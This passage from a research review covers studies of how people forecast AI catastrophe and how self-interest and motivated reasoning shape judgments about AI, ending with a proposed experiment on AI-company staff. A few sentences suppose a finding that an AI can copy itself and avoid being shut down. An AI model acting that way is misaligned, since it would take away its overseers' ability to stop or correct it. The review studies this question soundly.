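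The discovery itself could still change people's forecasts, despite the average of 5%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that such a finding would raise the sceptics' forecast from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase. But the sceptics thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030. Since they were already almost sure that METR would find nothing, hearing that it had found nothing would hardly change their forecast.

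The best question also closed so little of the gap because people who still disagree after a long discussion have probably used up most of the easy ways to agree. If two people knew of a question likely to bring them together, each could guess the answer and adjust her forecast now.

Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is most likely because people would take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of important new evidence. But they might also want to agree with their friends. If so, an engineer and her colleagues could each dismiss the danger until the others began to worry.

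In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether interviews with experts could produce better questions than the ones forecasters already discuss. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would substantially change their forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of extinction if that event did or didn't happen.

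The researchers compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. They scored each question by how much its answer would tell a forecaster about whether AI will cause extinction, as a percentage of what she would learn from knowing for certain. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average as the popular ones. The highest score was 6.3%, for a 2050 question about whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths without an effective response. The best popular question scored 0.28%.

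These small percentages are measured against a demanding standard, which is knowing for certain whether the catastrophe happens. In an example from the adversarial collaboration, a concerned participant starts with a 25% forecast of catastrophe and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. Her forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The researchers count a question like this as only 5–10% as informative as knowing the outcome for certain.

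The popular questions were more often about how fast AI was advancing, and less often about the harm it had done or whether its developers could control it. This suggests that many of the facts people argue about would hardly affect their forecasts of extinction. But there were only eight raters, who were relatively sceptical about the risk and had to judge unlikely and distant events quickly.

### What people say would change their minds

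Scores like these depend on forecasters knowing how they would react to new evidence. An engineer may sincerely say that a certain test result would double her estimate of the risk, then find something wrong with the test when the result arrives.

Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, studied this difference in political opinions. They surveyed 2,000 Americans about nine subjects, including climate change, taxes and racial bias in policing. Participants first guessed a relevant fact, such as how many of the past 20 years NASA counted among the hottest on record. For each subject, the researchers then randomly assigned people to three groups:

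- One group gave its opinion on a related question, such as whether the government should take strong action on climate change, without learning the fact.
- Another learned the fact (19 of the 20 years) and then gave its opinion.
- The last group said what its opinion would be if the fact were true, without learning whether it was.

People who only imagined learning the fact gave clearly different opinions from people who never saw it, which suggests that participants thought of themselves as open-minded. But people who actually learned the fact gave almost the same opinions, on average, as those who never saw it. The difference between imagined and real reactions was larger when the fact was unwelcome to a participant's side.

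This comparison avoids a problem discussed earlier, because the researchers used participants' own standard for how much a fact ought to change their opinion instead of setting one themselves. It also allows for people who think the fact is irrelevant, since they can say that it wouldn't change their opinion.

But some of the difference may come from how the researchers asked. People in the imagining group saw three possible values of the fact, one after another, and may have varied their answers because the question seemed to invite it. The result for unwelcome facts has a similar weakness. The researchers called a fact unwelcome to a person if it was further from the typical guess on that person's side than from the typical guess on the other side. Unwelcome facts were therefore more surprising, and people may expect to react strongly to a surprise. If they hardly react to any real fact,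 the difference will be larger for unwelcome facts even if nobody treats those facts more harshly.

At the end of the survey, the researchers told the imagining group that the fact was true. The group's opinions then moved most of the way to what they had said they would think, but only on the exact question they had answered before. On a closely related question, their opinions changed much less than their earlier answers implied. A week later, the effect on the original question had weakened but not disappeared.

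People may have kept to their earlier answers to look consistent, not because the fact had persuaded them. The method could still be useful for AI risk. Before a new system is tested, an engineer and a safety researcher could each write down the chance of catastrophe they would assign after each likely result. That would make it harder for either to decide afterwards that an unwelcome result didn't count. They would need to record that specific forecast, because someone who had only written down whether she would consider the system dangerous might still refuse to change her estimate of catastrophe.

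The adversarial collaboration has already collected some predictions of this kind. If METR or a similar group finds by 2030 that an AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down, researchers can ask the sceptics whether their forecasts have risen from 0.1% to 1%. A sceptic who still says 0.1% might have learned something else that reassured her, so researchers would need to ask her why. But she could not explain her answer by saying she had always considered such evidence unimportant.

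## Experiments on self-interest in judgments about AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether accuracy payments or shared facts change forecasts of AI risk among people whose employers or careers depend on AI. The closest experiments used members of the public. In some, researchers showed everyone the same figures about an AI system and checked whether people who like AI interpreted them differently from people who don't. In others, researchers told participants that AI threatened their jobs and then asked what they thought of AI.

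### The same figures, read differently

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested whether Germans' feelings about AI affect how they read data on its performance. Participants saw the results of an invented study and said which of two options had done better. One version was about how satisfied people were after applying for a parking permit:

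| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| AI alone | 202 | 41 | 83% |

Participants didn't see the last column, so they had to compare the proportions themselves. The right answer is AI, but someone who only notices that 348 is more than 202 will choose the clerks. The researchers swapped the numbers for some participants, so that the clerks were the right answer. Others saw the same figures for "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", with no mention of AI.

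A second study used two other topics, the safety of self-driving cars and whether psychiatrists or an AI program could better predict which prisoners would commit another serious crime after early release. In one version of the car table, conventional cars had a dangerous fault on 75 of 298 test drives (25%), and self-driving cars on 21 of 128 (16%).

Only 52% of the 1,692 participants in the parking study chose correctly, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The 2,464 participants in the other study were right 66% of the time about cars and 61% about prisoners. The prisoner and parking tables contained exactly the same numbers, so harder arithmetic can't explain why people did worse on parking.

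Before seeing the tables, participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI, such as whether they found it exciting or sinister. When the right answer about parking strongly suited their attitude, they were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who saw the neutral labels, and more than 20 points less likely when it strongly conflicted with their attitude. The pattern was similar for the question about cars. On the question about prisoners, an unwelcome answer made people do worse, but a welcome one didn't significantly improve their performance.

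With neutral labels, attitudes to AI made no difference, so the results can't be explained by one side being better at arithmetic. Opinions about whether the government should regulate AI more strictly had less effect than general attitudes. They had a clear effect only for prisoners, where an unwelcome answer made people up to 15 points less likely to choose correctly. But this comparison depends on how the researchers measured opinions, because a different question, about responsibility for judging AI, produced larger effects.

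Honest guessing could produce results similar to these, which Hemesath and Tepe interpret as motivated reasoning. Someone who can't work out the table, but thinks AI makes fewer mistakes than clerks, has a good reason to guess that AI did better. Suppose 4% of people worked out the parking table and everyone else guessed, which would give the observed 52% correct. If people who like AI guessed "AI" 71% of the time, they would be right 72% of the time when AI had done better and 32% of the time when the clerks had. Their accuracy would differ from 52% by 20 points in each direction, even though nobody in the example wants AI to win.

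Paying participants for accuracy would help separate the two explanations. Finding the right answer takes only two divisions, so a large enough payment should remove most of the guessing. If attitudes still affected the answers of people who had worked through the table, that would be better evidence of motivated reasoning. Participants received only the survey company's usual compensation, with no payment for accuracy.

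The studies are also limited evidence about AI professionals. The researchers compared people by how much they liked AI, not by whether they would gain or lose from it. Participants could also calculate the right answer from the tables, which isn't possible for the chance of an AI catastrophe. But the results do suggest that people can learn different things from the same data when they have to work out the percentages themselves, so researchers who want engineers and safety staff to learn the same thing should state the percentages.

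### Telling people that AI threatens their jobs

Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about losing their jobs to AI when they think it will happen soon. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three forecasts that "transformative AI" would cause job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060.

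The survey took place in March 2024, less than three years before the earliest date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), participants read about experts who expected AI and robots to replace workers from software engineers to nurses. They then estimated when their own jobs and other people's would be automated, said how worried they were, and gave their views on policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

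Shorter timelines generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of these policies, and barely changed their estimates of when automation would happen. When the researchers combined the three groups that had read forecasts, these people were more concerned than the control group about unemployment caused by technology, but their policy views were no different.

It is less clear which forecast caused the extra concern. UC Merced reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable, but it also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. The experiment could have missed small effects. With about 610 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between two groups, and less chance of detecting a smaller one.

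Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they didn't test how credible people found the forecasts. Their results therefore can't show whether a worker who dismisses a forecast of 2026 does so because she dreads losing her job or because the date seems too soon, as it might to someone with nothing to lose. The results also can't show how professionals would react. An engineer who has read hundreds of AI forecasts may learn nothing from another one, and her view of whether AI could kill a tenth of humanity may have little to do with when she expects to lose her job.

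*AI Dislocation and Economic Ideology* (Dollman, 2025) describes an experiment that came closer to giving people a stake at random. In mid-2024, Dollman and Adam Panish gave participants a short article about how AI would create winners and losers, followed by a four-question quiz. They said an algorithm would use the answers to predict how AI would affect each person's employment, but they actually assigned the predictions at random. They told half of the participants that people like them would probably gain income and prestige relative to others, and told the other half that people like them would probably lose both.

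People who received the good news were almost twice as likely to call AI important and a force for good, and half as likely to call it unimportant and harmful (6% compared with 12%). But the analysis included only 178 people, so those percentages represent about 5 and 11 people. The participants were also unusual. They came from a larger survey about the war in Gaza and took part in this experiment because they sided with neither Israel nor the Palestinians.

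The difference in opinions of AI may reflect wishful thinking, or people may have treated the prediction as evidence. If a seemingly expert algorithm predicts that AI will harm people like you, it is reasonable to think a little worse of AI. But not everyone believed the prediction. Among those who received good news, 23% gave a negative opinion of the feedback, and one participant suspected that the researchers had decided the results in advance. There was no control group, so it is unclear whether good news improved people's opinion of AI or bad news worsened it.

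The experiment was designed to study economic ideology, but the predictions had no significant effect on any measure of it, such as support for capitalist values. Dollman thinks the sample may have been too small, or a few sentences about the future may have been too weak to change such views.

Even if a personal stake in AI changes people's policy views, their beliefs about AI may be unbiased. Heinrich and Witko, in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, argue that self-interest and concern for society probably both shape what workers think about regulating AI. A translator who wants limits on AI to protect her income may have an accurate idea of what AI can do. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) recorded signatures of online petitions as well as survey answers in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A signature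 is better evidence of sincerity than a survey answer, but it shows what someone wants rather than how likely she thinks a disaster is.

Other researchers have planned or begun related experiments. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a plan to show 1,500 people one of three videos, about how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated topic in economics. They plan to measure expectations about jobs and income, but the public plan mentions neither payment for accuracy nor AI professionals. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, on the programme of an April 2026 conference, uses an experiment that corrects people's beliefs about the risk of automation in their own jobs. Fossett et al. (2026), in *Anticipating AI*, registered a trial on beliefs about technological progress but are keeping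 its design secret so that participants don't learn about it.

### Evidence from insiders and from a public debate

Researchers have also studied existential risk and AI company staff directly, though without random assignment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard University. Their average estimate of the probability of an AI existential catastrophe rose by 6 percentage points. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

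People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most. Before the event, they gave much the same estimates as people who knew more, but after both groups heard the same arguments, their estimates were higher. Some attendees may have raised their estimates because they thought the organisers wanted them to, and there was no comparison group of people who didn't attend. But the result suggests a difficulty for experiments on professionals. If facts are new to outsiders but familiar to engineers, only the outsiders may change their forecasts, and the engineers will look stubborn even if they have no bias.

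AI company staff differ from the public in what they expect AI to do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at Anthropic and American adults. 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

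Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff said it cuts task time to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults. Motivated reasoning or selection could produce this gap, but staff may also have better information.

The survey also provides some evidence against the idea that staff play down the harm. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was very similar in strength. If staff wanted to believe that powerful AI would be harmless, the relationship might be weaker among them. But this evidence covers only jobs, and staff might still be biased about whether their company can prevent a catastrophe. They were also answering questions from their own employer, which could have influenced their answers.

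### A more decisive experiment

An experiment on Argentina's 2023 presidential election offers a useful model, although it did not involve AI. *Motivated Forecasts Experimental Evidence from the Presidential Elections in Argentina* (2025) reports that researchers asked 1,162 people to forecast economic indicators under different candidates. They varied whether people had an incentive to be accurate and whether they saw the current figures. The incentive reduced the gap between people's forecasts for the different candidates. Seeing the current figures made forecasts less spread out but didn't reduce that gap.

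For AI, researchers could recruit engineers at AI companies and compare them with machine-learning researchers who have no financial ties to those companies. They should analyse safety staff separately, so that opposite biases don't cancel out. The researchers would then assign people within each group at random to four conditions:

| | No shared facts | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | Forecast only | Forecast after reading the facts |
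| Payment for accuracy | Forecast for money | Forecast for money after reading the facts |

The fixed fee should equal the average accuracy payment, so that the groups expect the same amount but earn it differently. People who don't see the facts should read an equally long text about another subject, similar to the unrelated video that Bottan and Preuss plan to use. That text shouldn't contain probabilities, because they could anchor people's forecasts.

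The questions need to resolve within a year or two. Researchers could adapt the Forecasting Research Institute's questions about smaller AI disasters, restrictions on model releases and financial losses from cybercrime, with earlier deadlines and a fixed date for scoring every answer. They should avoid questions about a participant's own employer, since an engineer might already know the answer or be able to influence it.

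Once the questions resolve, researchers can also see who was wrong and in which direction. For example, if engineers paid a fixed fee predict fewer incidents than occur, and engineers paid for accuracy come closer, that would suggest that their stake usually makes their forecasts too low. But one unusually bad year could make every low forecast wrong, so researchers would need many questions about different kinds of events.

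All participants could also give an unpaid forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If those who earned money for accuracy on the short-range questions also answered this one differently from the others, the payment might have changed how they think about AI risk more generally. If they didn't, researchers would learn less, because people may reason carefully about cybercrime next year but not about extinction.

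The experiment still couldn't show that working for an AI company caused the engineers' beliefs, because any remaining gap could result from selection. The share lottery described earlier could test whether a stake can create a gap, but a few shares would be a much smaller stake than a career.

### How many people it would take

The main practical problem is finding enough insiders. To estimate how many a study needs, researchers can measure forecasts in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale, a change from 1% to 2% is much larger than a change from 50% to 51%, which makes sense for rare events. The scale can't represent a forecast of 0%, so researchers would have to replace zeros with a small number, which they should choose in advance.

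Suppose engineers' and outsiders' forecasts differ by 1 in log-odds on average, so that if the typical outsider says 10%, the typical engineer says about 4%. Suppose also that payment halves this gap by raising the typical engineer's forecast to about 6%, and that forecasts within each group have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, which puts about two thirds of the outsiders' answers between 1.5% and 45%.

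To measure the effect of payment, researchers need four averages, for engineers and outsiders with and without payment. They calculate the gap with payment and subtract the gap without it. If there are *n* people behind each average and the standard deviation is *σ*, each average has a variance of σ²/*n*, and the variance of the result is 4σ²/*n*. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level, they need

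n = 4σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

With σ = 2 and *d* = 0.5, *n* is about 500. So the experiment needs about 2,000 people, half of them engineers. The total depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | People per average | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Payment halves a gap of 1 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Payment removes a third of a gap of 1 | 1,130 | 4,500 |
| Payment halves a gap of 1, but the standard deviation is 1.5 | 280 | 1,130 |
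| Payment halves a gap of 2 | 125 | 500 |

Researchers could also use the same 2,000 people to test the effect of shared facts by showing the facts to half of each group. Each of the eight combinations of group, payment and facts would then have about 250 people. But this sample would be too small to show reliably whether payment works better when people have the facts. Researchers would need about 8,000 people to detect a difference of 0.5 between payment's effects with and without the facts.

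By comparison, the 2026 study of AI's economic effects by Karger and colleagues included only 52 AI company staff and policy researchers. Even if all 52 counted as insiders and were compared with 52 outsiders, the researchers would have only about a 10% chance of detecting that payment had halved the gap. Unlimited outsiders would raise that chance to about 15%, because the insiders' averages would still be uncertain.

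Additional outsiders are more useful when there are already several hundred insiders. For example, 600 engineers and about 3,100 outsiders would provide the same 80% chance as 1,000 of each. Asking each person more questions would also reduce the number of people needed. If everyone answered ten questions, and a person's answers to different questions had a correlation of 0.3, averaging them would reduce the total from 2,000 people to about 740, assuming the gap and the effect of payment are about the same for every question.

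Recruiting even a few hundred engineers could be hard. At the industry response rate in the economics study, researchers would have to send about 73,000 invitations to recruit 1,000 engineers. A survey that took 20 minutes instead of eight hours would presumably get a higher response rate. AI companies could help by inviting their own staff, but engineers might then doubt that their answers were anonymous.
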